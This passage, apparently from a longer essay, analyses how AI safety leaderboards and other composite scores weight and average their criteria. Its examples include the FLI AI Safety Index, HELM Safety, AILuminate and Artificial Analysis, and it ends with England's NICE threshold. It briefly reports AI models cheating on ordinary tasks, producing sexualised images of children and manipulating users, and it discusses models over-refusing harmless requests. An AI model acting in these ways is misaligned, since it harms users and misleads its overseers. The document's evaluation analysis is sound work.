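Drinkall kept the measures of harm separate, but the public mostly hears about AI safety through safety leaderboards, which publicly rank AI models or companies by a safety score. These leaderboards compare chatbots and their makers instead of mission plans, using test results or expert grades as criteria, but somebody still has to choose, scale and combine the criteria. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built.

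### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit published in July, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The method has four steps:

1. The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence for the domains they know about, and give each company a letter grade for each of those domains.
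3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

Each domain has a sixth of the total, or 16.7 per cent, however many indicators it contains. If the reviewers counted the indicators within a domain equally, each indicator would have this share of the total:

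| Domain | Indicators | Share per indicator | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 4.2% | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% | B+ |

A plain average lets a point gained in one domain offset a point lost in any other. Existential Safety covers whether a company is prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Information Sharing includes whether it publishes its chatbot's standing instructions and whether it answered the institute's survey. Anthropic's D+ in the first and B+ in the second average to a C+, the same as if it had earned a C+ in both. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for existential risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Someone who thinks that losing control of AI could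 kill everyone would be unlikely to accept that a company can make up for such a plan by publishing more documents.

Letter grades add further trade-offs because the gaps between them are unequal. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. Going from an F to a D- therefore adds as much to a company's average as going from a D+ to a C. Letters can also make a small change look large. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.28 in the new one. A C+ requires 2.3, so the new scorecard shows a fall to C, although the text of the new edition still gives OpenAI a C+.

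### Weights at the reviewers' discretion

Within a domain, the institute sets no weights and lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters. The advantage is that a serious harm can outweigh good test results. xAI's model had the same average as Google's on three of the four sets of benchmark results that the reviewers saw, and a better one on the fourth. But Google got a C for Current Harms and xAI got an F, largely because of reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of children on a huge scale. With fixed equal weights, good test results could have offset much of the effect of those reports on xAI's grade.

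The disadvantage is that nobody outside the panel can see the trade-offs. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split between A and F. Reviewers also differed in how they treated a company with no reported whistleblower cases. Some found little to evaluate, while others counted the absence of reported retaliation in the company's favour. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use discretion and keeping the grades consistent.

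### How much military use counts

Military use of AI was a new indicator in the 2026 edition. It is one of nine indicators in its domain. If the six domains count equally, and so do the indicators within each domain, military use has 1/54 of the total weight, or just under 2 per cent. Answering the institute's survey has 1/60. The three whistleblowing indicators together have 12.5 per cent, nearly seven times as much as military use, because their domain has only four indicators. Probably nobody decided that whistleblowing matters that much more than military use.

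Adding the indicator didn't give harm a larger share of the total either. Current Harms grew from seven indicators to nine but still made up a sixth of the total. If its indicators are weighted equally, the share of each older one, such as user privacy, fell from 2.4 per cent of the total to 1.9.

Reviewers could give military use more than an equal share of the domain's grade, but it could never count for more than the domain's one-sixth of the total score. Even if every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for the whole domain because of its military work, its total would have dropped by at most half a point, and it would still have come second if the other companies' grades were unchanged.

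The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the Minab school strike, which the company has neither confirmed nor denied. Reviewers also praised its refusal to allow domestic surveillance, and its B- for Current Harms was the best grade of the nine companies. An average lets high scores offset low ones, so a company can rank first while doing something its graders object to, and a C+ doesn't mean that it is safe. Anthropic's ranking is uncomfortable but not contradictory, although Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls it a contradiction at the heart of the index.

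More seriously, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. A weighted sum gives each criterion the same weight for every option, but here military use may have counted against Anthropic and hardly at all against its competitors. The reviewers may have had a good reason, since the evidence about Anthropic was unusually specific. The institute also listed the Minab strike under two indicators, military use and major safety incidents, so a reviewer who considered the indicators one at a time could have counted it twice.

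### Averaging tests of models

Other leaderboards rank models by test results, without a panel. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2024, take the plain average of five tests. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the results from May 2026 for the companies' main models at the time. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had almost the same average:

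| Test | What a high score means | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuses plainly dangerous requests | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| BBQ | Answers questions without relying on stereotypes | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Resists people who try to provoke harmful answers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | Tells harmless requests from harmful ones | 0.90 | 0.46 |
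| Average | | 0.80 | 0.81 |

An employer who wants help with job applications should care a great deal about the difference on BBQ. A software helpdesk should care more about XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Judging by the average alone, both would conclude that the two models are about equally safe.

Weighting the tests equally also gives unequal weights to their questions when the tests differ in length. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and XSTest has 450, so one dangerous answer on SimpleSafetyTests lowers the combined score as much as four and a half mistakes on XSTest. This ratio comes from the sizes of the two tests and would change if somebody added prompts to either, though it may be about right given how dangerous the requests in SimpleSafetyTests are.

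XSTest is the only one of the five tests that penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, and roughly half of its prompts are harmless. A model that answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions correctly and refused everything else would therefore score about 0.9 overall. This useless model would have beaten five of the eight models in the May results. XSTest also barely distinguishes the best models now, since they all score well above 0.9 on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated.

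The choice of test conditions can also change the rankings. Kaiyom and colleagues repeated HarmBench on nine models with automated attacks, and scores fell by 26 per cent on average. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini without the attacks (0.90 to 0.85) but lower with them (0.60 to 0.77). Anyone building a leaderboard has to decide whether to rank models by how they respond to ordinary users or to determined attackers, and running more tests can't settle that.

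### When a result is missing

The May results contain a different kind of hidden weight. Google's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its listed average, 0.87, covers only the other four tests. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70, barely above Mistral's 0.67. A zero on multiple-choice questions probably means that something went wrong with the test, since guessing would score higher, so it makes sense to ignore it. But Google's average leaves out a test on which several competitors did badly. Leaving BBQ out for every model would move xAI's from a tie with Google's to a clear lead, 0.94 to 0.87.

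A missing test result may also have affected the ranking in the Risk Index of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests of risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Alibaba's model has no result for one of the six, a test of how well AI agents resist manipulation. Its average over the other five is 56.3, just ahead of Google's model at 57.7. Alibaba's model would have fallen behind Google's if it had scored above 64.5 on the missing test, as five of the seven other models with results did.

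When a leaderboard leaves out a model's missing test result, it gives that test a weight of zero for that model and spreads the weight over the other tests. It could instead list the model without a rank, or show the best and worst ranks the model could have, depending on the missing result.

### Grades relative to other models

The industry consortium MLCommons replaced scores with five grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes version 1.0 of AILuminate, which it applied to models from 2024. Software sends each model prompts about 12 kinds of hazard and counts how many responses break the rules. The grade depends on how this share compares with that of a reference system, which combines the results of two of the safest small open models. If the reference breaks the rules in 2 per cent of its responses, the grades work out as follows:

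| Grade | Compared with the reference | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Fixed target | Below 0.1% |

Under the MLCommons grades, models at 1.1 and 2.9 per cent are both Good, while one at 3.1 per cent is Fair. If better small models lower the reference to 1 per cent, a model that stays at 2 per cent drops from Good to Fair. MLCommons acknowledges this and warns that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, not an absence of risk. Relative grades suit a buyer who has to pick one of today's models, but they are less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether any of them is safe enough.

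The overall grade also counts every violation equally, whether the response helps someone build a chemical weapon or infringes a copyright. The number of prompts about each hazard therefore determines its weight. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard as well.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models on a single quantity, the estimated cost to an attacker of defeating their safeguards, and so avoids weighting different goods against each other. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold.

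### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index built around the trade-off between caution and usefulness. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals counted. The index therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The results come from five tests, including an adapted version of Scale AI's FORTRESS, which pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart.

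Artificial Analysis combines the rates with a "refusal-weighted mean". The phrase implies that refusal has more than half of the weight, but the ranking can depend on how much more. Take two invented models and an ordinary weighted average. Model A refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones. Model B manages 94 and 96 per cent. If w is the weight of refusal, Model A leads when

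99w + 80(1 − w) > 94w + 96(1 − w)

which simplifies to 5w > 16(1 − w), or w > 16/21. Model A therefore comes first only if refusal has more than about 76 per cent of the weight. At that point, one percentage point of refusals offsets 3.2 points of harmless requests answered.

The leaderboards' different rules would rank the same two models differently:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
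| Average, 50% for refusal | 89.5 | 95.0 | B |
| Average, 75% for refusal | 94.3 | 94.5 | B |
| Average, 80% for refusal | 95.2 | 94.4 | A |
| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 88.5 | 95.0 | B |
| Roughly HELM Safety's proportions, without BBQ | 96.6 | 94.3 | A |
| Harmful requests only, as in AILuminate | 99 | 94 | A |

The harmonic mean of two rates is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which pulls the result towards the lower rate. HiveTrace uses it to rank filters that screen content for AI systems. A model that refuses every request scores zero on the harmonic mean because it answers no harmless ones. A weighted average that puts 80 per cent of the weight on refusing harmful requests gives the same model 80 points, slightly more than a model that refuses 75 per cent of harmful requests and answers 99 per cent of harmless ones.

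Whether 3.2 points is a reasonable trade-off depends on how many harmful and harmless requests people send. Suppose each model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones on the same subjects. Model A gives 50 fewer harmful answers than Model B but turns away 1,440 more people with harmless questions, or about 29 for each harmful answer it prevents. If there were as many harmful requests as harmless ones, it would turn away only 3.2 more for each. Because the weights apply to percentages, the same weights can imply very different trade-offs between preventing harmful answers and turning away people with harmless questions.

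Even 29 needless refusals may be justified if they prevent one answer that would have helped someone build a weapon. Artificial Analysis favours refusal because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. But the firm also wants to help users choose a model for their own purposes, which differ. A single weight can't suit both a school that might accept many needless refusals and a security company that might not, because its staff ask about attacks all day.

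### What the Safety Index leaves out

The firm deliberately omits areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias, manipulation and ideological preference. It also omits data privacy, where much depends on context, and plans to add these areas later. This is a sensible way to start, because a test needs correct answers, but for now a model that manipulates its users loses no points for it, even though the score is called a Safety Index. The score also still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide how many refused questions offset one harmful answer.

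Industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, helped identify the harms of most concern. They know what business customers worry about, but people who use chatbots at home might have ranked manipulation higher.

The test conditions also favour some models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. It does this because a motivated attacker would also leave the filters out. A company that plans to add a filter to an open model needs a different comparison. In AILuminate's results, one small Mistral model rose from Fair to Good when its output was moderated.

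### The case for a single number

The Future of Life Institute's report runs to more than 100 pages, and few buyers or voters will read it all. The press reported the result in a form people could use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gave the highest grade in its headline, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* named the highest-ranked company. A public ranking also gives a company near the bottom a reason to improve, which a long appendix probably doesn't.

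A shared score also makes it harder for developers to choose their own tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate the leading models. If each developer reports results from a different handful of tests, every developer can look good. A fixed set of tests with fixed weights prevents this, even if the weights are debatable.

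However, "safety" means different things on different leaderboards, so the winners differ. The institute's 2026 report gives these scores for five companies. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that conflict with regulations or company policies.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | CAIS Risk Index (lower is safer) | Company grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 2.66 |
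| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | 2.01 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | 0.87 |

Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, but both companies got a D- overall. The rankings and the grades can both be right, because a company can train a cautious chatbot and still have no published plan for dangerous AI. eWeek points out that a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave. A buyer choosing a chatbot for customers and a legislator deciding which companies to worry about should therefore look at different scores.

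Statistical evidence also indicates that one score is not enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Many benchmarks duplicate one another, so an average can count strict refusal several times under different names. Reporting three scores, one for each factor, would fix much of this. A single overall ranking would still require weights, which the analysis can't supply because it shows how models differ without establishing which differences matter.

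Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each test separately. Its page for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, lists failure rates of 5.7 per cent for safeguards against chemical misuse and 6.2 per cent for those against biological misuse, and a rate of 8.0 per cent for cheating on ordinary tasks. Readers can see every result because none is folded into an average, but they have to weigh the 17 benchmarks themselves, and a developer can advertise whichever result is best.

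A leaderboard can keep its single score and still let readers disagree with it by publishing the component scores and exact weights alongside, as Qin and colleagues did for their robot benchmark. For its separate Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) lists weights such as 10 per cent for accuracy on a knowledge test and 5 per cent for not making up answers. With these weights, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in made-up answers. A buyer who has the two rates for Models A and B could also set a ceiling instead of a weight. One who tolerates harmful answers to at most 2 per cent of harmful requests has to choose Model A, while one who tolerates 10 per cent can choose Model B and get more questions answered.

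## How far a ranking depends on its weights

When a leaderboard publishes its component scores, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how changing the weights, or any other choice behind a composite score, affects the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, people who disagree about the weights can still agree on it.

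### The break-even weight

The simplest test is to change one weight until two options tie. In the two-plan example with the original ranges, let w be the weight of deaths, so that time has 1 − w. Plan B leads when

0.9w + 0.25(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.667(1 − w)

which simplifies to 0.3w > 0.417(1 − w), or w > 0.58. Plan B therefore wins once deaths carry more than about 58 per cent of the weight. This is the same threshold as 8⅓ minutes per death, written as a weight. The commander may find it easier to work with than an exact rate, because she only has to decide which side of it she is on.

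With more than two criteria, raising one weight means lowering others, and the analyst has to choose which. The British government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* has an example with four criteria. These are its two leading options:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15% | Total with weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10% |
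|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Option C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |

Option C takes the lead when the second criterion's weight passes about 59 per cent, if the other weights change in the proportions the guide uses. However, an earlier table in the guide gives Option C a score of 40 on the first criterion instead of 80. With that score, Option A wins under both sets of weights, by 82.5 to 75 in the second case, so the inconsistent score affects the result more than moving ten percentage points of weight does.

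### Drawing weights at random

Changing one weight at a time can miss reversals in the ranking that occur only when several weights change together. Lahdelma and colleagues introduced a method in 1998 that draws thousands of sets of weights at random and ranks the options under each set. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) describes the method's main output, the share of sets that put each option in each place.

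Suppose the commander also considers the compromise, Plan D. If every weight for deaths between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the results are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (20 min, 4 deaths) | 58% | 4% | 38% |
| Plan B (45 min, 1 death) | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Plan D (40 min, 2 deaths) | 0% | 83% | 17% |

Plan D never comes first, but it rarely comes last either, which might interest a commander whose officers can't agree.

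Analysts can also use the method to work backwards from a plan to the values that would justify it. They average all the sets of weights that rank the plan first, as *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains. The average weight on deaths is 0.29 for Plan A, or about 2.5 minutes per death, and 0.79 for Plan B, or about 23 minutes per death. An officer who favours Plan A can then ask whether he agrees with 2.5 minutes per death.

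The 58 per cent depends on the range set for deaths, so it is not the probability that Plan A is the right choice. If the range is 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, Plan B comes first under 59 per cent of the weightings instead of 42, even though nobody's opinion about deaths has changed. This happens because drawing weights evenly between 0 and 1 puts half of the draws below six minutes per death with the 0 to 10 range, and half below 12 minutes with the 0 to 5 range.

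Restricting the weights to reasonable ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the commander accepts any rate from 6 to 12 minutes, Plan A wins in 49 per cent of cases when the software draws evenly from the weights, and in 39 per cent when it draws evenly from the rates. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution of weights as information about preferences, which seems right. Someone has to supply that distribution, and an even one is no more neutral than equal weights.

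### When no weighting can change the order

Some comparisons don't need any of this. Plan E takes 50 minutes with 2 expected deaths, so Plan B is both faster and less deadly. Analysts say that Plan B dominates Plan E. The difference between their scores is

Σ wᵢ × (vᵢ(B) − vᵢ(E))

and every term is positive as long as the weights are. Changing the ranges doesn't help Plan E, and neither does curving the scales, provided that fewer deaths and fewer minutes still score higher.

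A weighted sum changes linearly as the weights move from one set to another, so an option that leads at both ends also leads everywhere in between. An analyst who wants to know whether an option leads at every rate from 6 to 12 minutes therefore only has to check those two rates.

Qin and colleagues recommend testing a robot benchmark with at least three sets of weights and reporting any reversals in the ranking. If the ranking doesn't change, they consider the choice of weights "non-critical". A robot that leads under all three sets also leads under every mixture of them, but it may still lose under other weights. The three sets should therefore differ as much as the views of the people who will use the ranking.

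Dominance also holds only for the criteria on the list. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives an example in which other options dominate two of the six. It warns that eliminating the two would be premature because the list leaves out cost, and they could be much cheaper. Similarly, if the list leaves out water supply, a version of Plan A that takes 19 minutes instead of 20 dominates the original even if it saves the minute by cutting off a district's water.

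### Reweighting the company grades

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, whose overall score is the plain average of six domain grades, is a good candidate for this kind of test. The institute publishes each company's letter in each domain, so anyone can convert the letters to numbers and change the weights. The table shows what happens if the Current Harms domain has no weight and the other five count equally:

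| Company | Published score | Average of the six letters | Average without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

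The top four companies keep their places. xAI, which had ranked seventh because of its F for Current Harms, rises to fifth, above Alibaba and Z.ai.

These figures are approximate, because the letters appear to be rounded down. With the original weights, they put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, although Z.ai's published score is slightly higher. xAI's rise is likely but not certain, because an F can stand for any average below 0.7. xAI would certainly come fifth if its average for Current Harms was below about 0.3, but if it was higher, the order would depend on decimals that the institute doesn't publish.

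If scores are calculated from the letter grades, xAI passes Z.ai when the weight of Current Harms falls from 16.7 per cent to about 10 per cent, but it passes Alibaba only when the weight falls to about 3 per cent, which is an extreme change. To choose that weight, a reader would have to think the domain hardly matters, even though it covers the reports of sexualised images of children that earned xAI its F.

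The other result is much firmer. In every domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than any of the six companies below them. A higher letter grade means a higher average however the scores were rounded, so no weighting of the six domains could move another company into the top three. Meta's fourth place is less secure, because the letter grades suggest Alibaba would overtake it if Current Harms had more than about 39 per cent of the weight.

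Anthropic doesn't quite dominate OpenAI. Both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads there. Since they share a letter grade, the lead must be smaller than 0.4 points, the distance from a C+ to a B-. Even if the lead were 0.4 points, OpenAI would come first only if Risk Assessment had at least about 57 per cent of the total weight, with the rest spread equally.

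These tests vary only the weights between domains. The reviewers also weighted the indicators inside each domain, but outsiders can't vary those weights because they don't know them.

### A leaderboard with thousands of models

Near the top of a long list, the order can be much more fragile. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a leaderboard of AI capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 run by the AI company Hugging Face. It ranked 4,576 models by their average on six tests. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often a different model came first. They repeated this with weights that stayed closer to equality or strayed further from it:

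| How far a weight typically strays from 16.7% (standard deviation) | Share of draws with a new leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 30 points | 63% |

The second row shows a moderate change, with most weights between about 10 and 23 per cent. Nobody could easily show that such weights are worse than equal ones, yet they change the leader about one time in five. In the third row, where all sets of weights are equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The usual leader ranked only 441st on the mathematics test.

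This may matter little to someone choosing a model. With thousands of entries, the best few are likely to have almost the same score, so picking the second-best by mistake may do little harm. It matters more to a company that advertises first place.

Sha and Zhao also removed tests. Two of the six, MMLU-Pro and BBH, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six tests counted nearly the same thing twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth. Nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, and about 97 per cent of all pairs of models kept their order, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. When they kept only three tests, chosen to overlap as little as possible, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

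They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the weights do. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing a test cuts its weight to zero, a much bigger change than the moderate ones in the table. But leaderboard builders tend to argue about which tests to include and then weight those equally, so in practice the choice of tests probably does affect the ranking more.

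### Tests that pull in opposite directions

The overlap between MMLU-Pro and BBH at least left both tests rewarding the same models. Safety tests can reward opposite behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each AI model as a pupil and each prompt as an exam question. The probability of a safe answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

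where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks and then checked which abilities go together.

Three of the benchmarks concern refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are about −0.67 and −0.77. The mean of these three correlations is −0.18, so averaging the benchmarks combines results that conflict overall. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks measured how strictly a model refuses, the mean correlation rose to 0.78. A ranking based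 on 25 well-chosen prompts then had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79 before the reversal.

But the aligned score isn't a better safety score, because reversing OR-Bench-Hard gives a model points for refusing harmless questions. In the previous section's example, Model B beat the stricter Model A by 95 to 89.5 with equal weights. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, Model A leads by 59.5 to 49, and a model that refuses everything gets 100. The reversed version makes sense for measuring strictness, but hardly anyone wants a model to be strict for its own sake.

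For someone choosing a model, the negative correlation reflects a tradeoff, not a defect to correct. Models that do well on one side tend to do badly on the other, so people need to decide how much of each they want. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that any combined score "encodes a substantive choice", and they want evaluators to justify their weights.

A proof by Sha and Zhao shows how little the total can reveal in such cases. If two standardised test scores have a correlation of r, no total with positive weights can have a correlation above

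√((1 + r) ÷ 2)

with both of them. For correlations of −0.67 and −0.77, the limits are 0.41 and 0.34. A reader who knows only a model's total on two such tests therefore knows rather little about either result, however carefully somebody chose the weights.

### Who marks the answers

Someone has to decide which answers were unsafe before a test result can be weighted. Usually another AI model does this, following written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and their scorers. Each scorer consists of the judging model, its instructions, its scale and its threshold for "unsafe". They gave each set of prompts to 13 open models and had all five scorers mark the same answers, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

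The five scorers disagreed widely on prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. That benchmark's own scorer marked 97 per cent of the answers as unsafe, because it counts almost anything that resembles an answer. The other four gave rates of roughly 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent. JailbreakBench's scorer had the strictest standard of evidence, calling an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details.

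Over all the combinations, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more than the prompts for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because their sample was small. They didn't separate the effects of a scorer's parts, so the difference could come from the judging model, the instructions or the threshold.

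A harsher scorer doesn't necessarily change a ranking, because it may lower every model's score by the same amount. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rankings without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished the models. The safest and least safe models then mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved, and one model tuned for finance ranged over nine of the 13 positions. Buyers are more likely to need a ranking for models in the middle, since they can spot a very unsafe model without a ranking.

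If a buyer sets a limit on unsafe answers, a scorer's harshness matters even when the ranking stays the same. A company that rejects any model with more than 20 per cent unsafe answers could accept a typical model under one scorer and reject it under another for the same answers.

Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. They ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average was only 0.29 on privacy. Many of the disputed prompts were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers object to any substantial explanation, while others object only to usable instructions. Choosing between these standards is a value judgment about what counts as harm, and it affects the score before any weights are applied.

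### Stable rankings of the wrong things

An analyst who varied only the weights would have missed these disagreements between scorers, along with anything the builder never measured. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents and probably understates harms such as damage to education and the concentration of power. The top three companies lead under every weighting of the six domains, but that doesn't show whether they would lead on a measure of those harms.

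A stable ranking may discourage people from looking for what the score leaves out, because the ranking seems to have passed a test. Goecks and Waytowich rated military plans with a video-game score that leaves out civilians. Under that score, a plan ranks first whatever the weights if it crosses more bridges without retreating, destroys more enemy units and loses fewer friendly ones than every other plan.

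## Why weights go unrevised and what gets them changed

A builder whose ranking has held up in a sensitivity analysis has little reason to reopen the weights, but some builders do make changes. The network that ranks US patients for donated lungs changed its score less than seven months after launching it, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reweighted two AI indexes within a fortnight. England's health assessor, however, kept the same exchange rate between money and health for 26 years. These scores are all public, so we can't infer from them how often armed forces revise weights they keep secret.

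### What holds weights in place

Changing the weights makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026, the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. A reader who missed the rebuild might think open models had suddenly fallen further behind. People who use an index to track progress therefore have good reason to want the weights kept the same. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which follows capability over time on one scale, so that the main index can keep changing.

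Convenience also keeps weights unchanged. Qin and colleagues made equal weights the default in their robot benchmark and recommended trying others, but anyone who runs the software without editing the settings uses the default. Outsiders also can't easily object to weights that are kept secret.

Some weights also go unrevised because they settled a dispute. In Denver, the city council and its critics could not agree on how to weight the criteria for choosing police bullets, so they accepted equal weights. Anyone who later proposed giving more weight to bystander safety would have reopened the dispute.

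Finally, a weight may go unrevised because nobody has both the authority to change it and the job of checking it. This seems to be part of why England's threshold for new medicines lasted so long.

### England's price for a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines are good enough value for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer and better life. A medicine normally had to cost no more than an extra £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added (NICE, 2025). This threshold sets an exchange rate between money and health in easily understood units.

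NICE had not formally raised its cost-effectiveness threshold since it was founded in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). Inflation reduced the threshold's real value over that time, so the NHS was offering less and less for a year of health without anyone having to decide that it should. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £30,000 buys after 26 years what about £18,000 bought at the start.

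In its answers to common questions, NICE explains that the government should decide such matters in a tax-funded health service, and that no government had chosen to change the core threshold. But a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) confirms that ministers had no legal power to order a change. Governments instead allowed NICE to add exceptions. For ultra-rare diseases, for example, it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Each exception helped an identifiable group of patients and left the core threshold unchanged.

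Pressure from trade and industrial policy finally moved the threshold. On 1 December 2025, the government announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, to apply from April 2026. NICE said the change was meant to improve conditions for pharmaceutical companies in the UK. It accompanied a deal with the United States to eliminate tariffs on pharmaceutical products, as pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* describes.

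Eight days after announcing the new threshold range, the government opened a five-week consultation on giving ministers the power to set it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 203 respondents opposed a plan to free NICE from its duty to consult on changes that ministers order. Many feared political interference. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it affects how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. The regulations were due to come into force on 24 March 2026.

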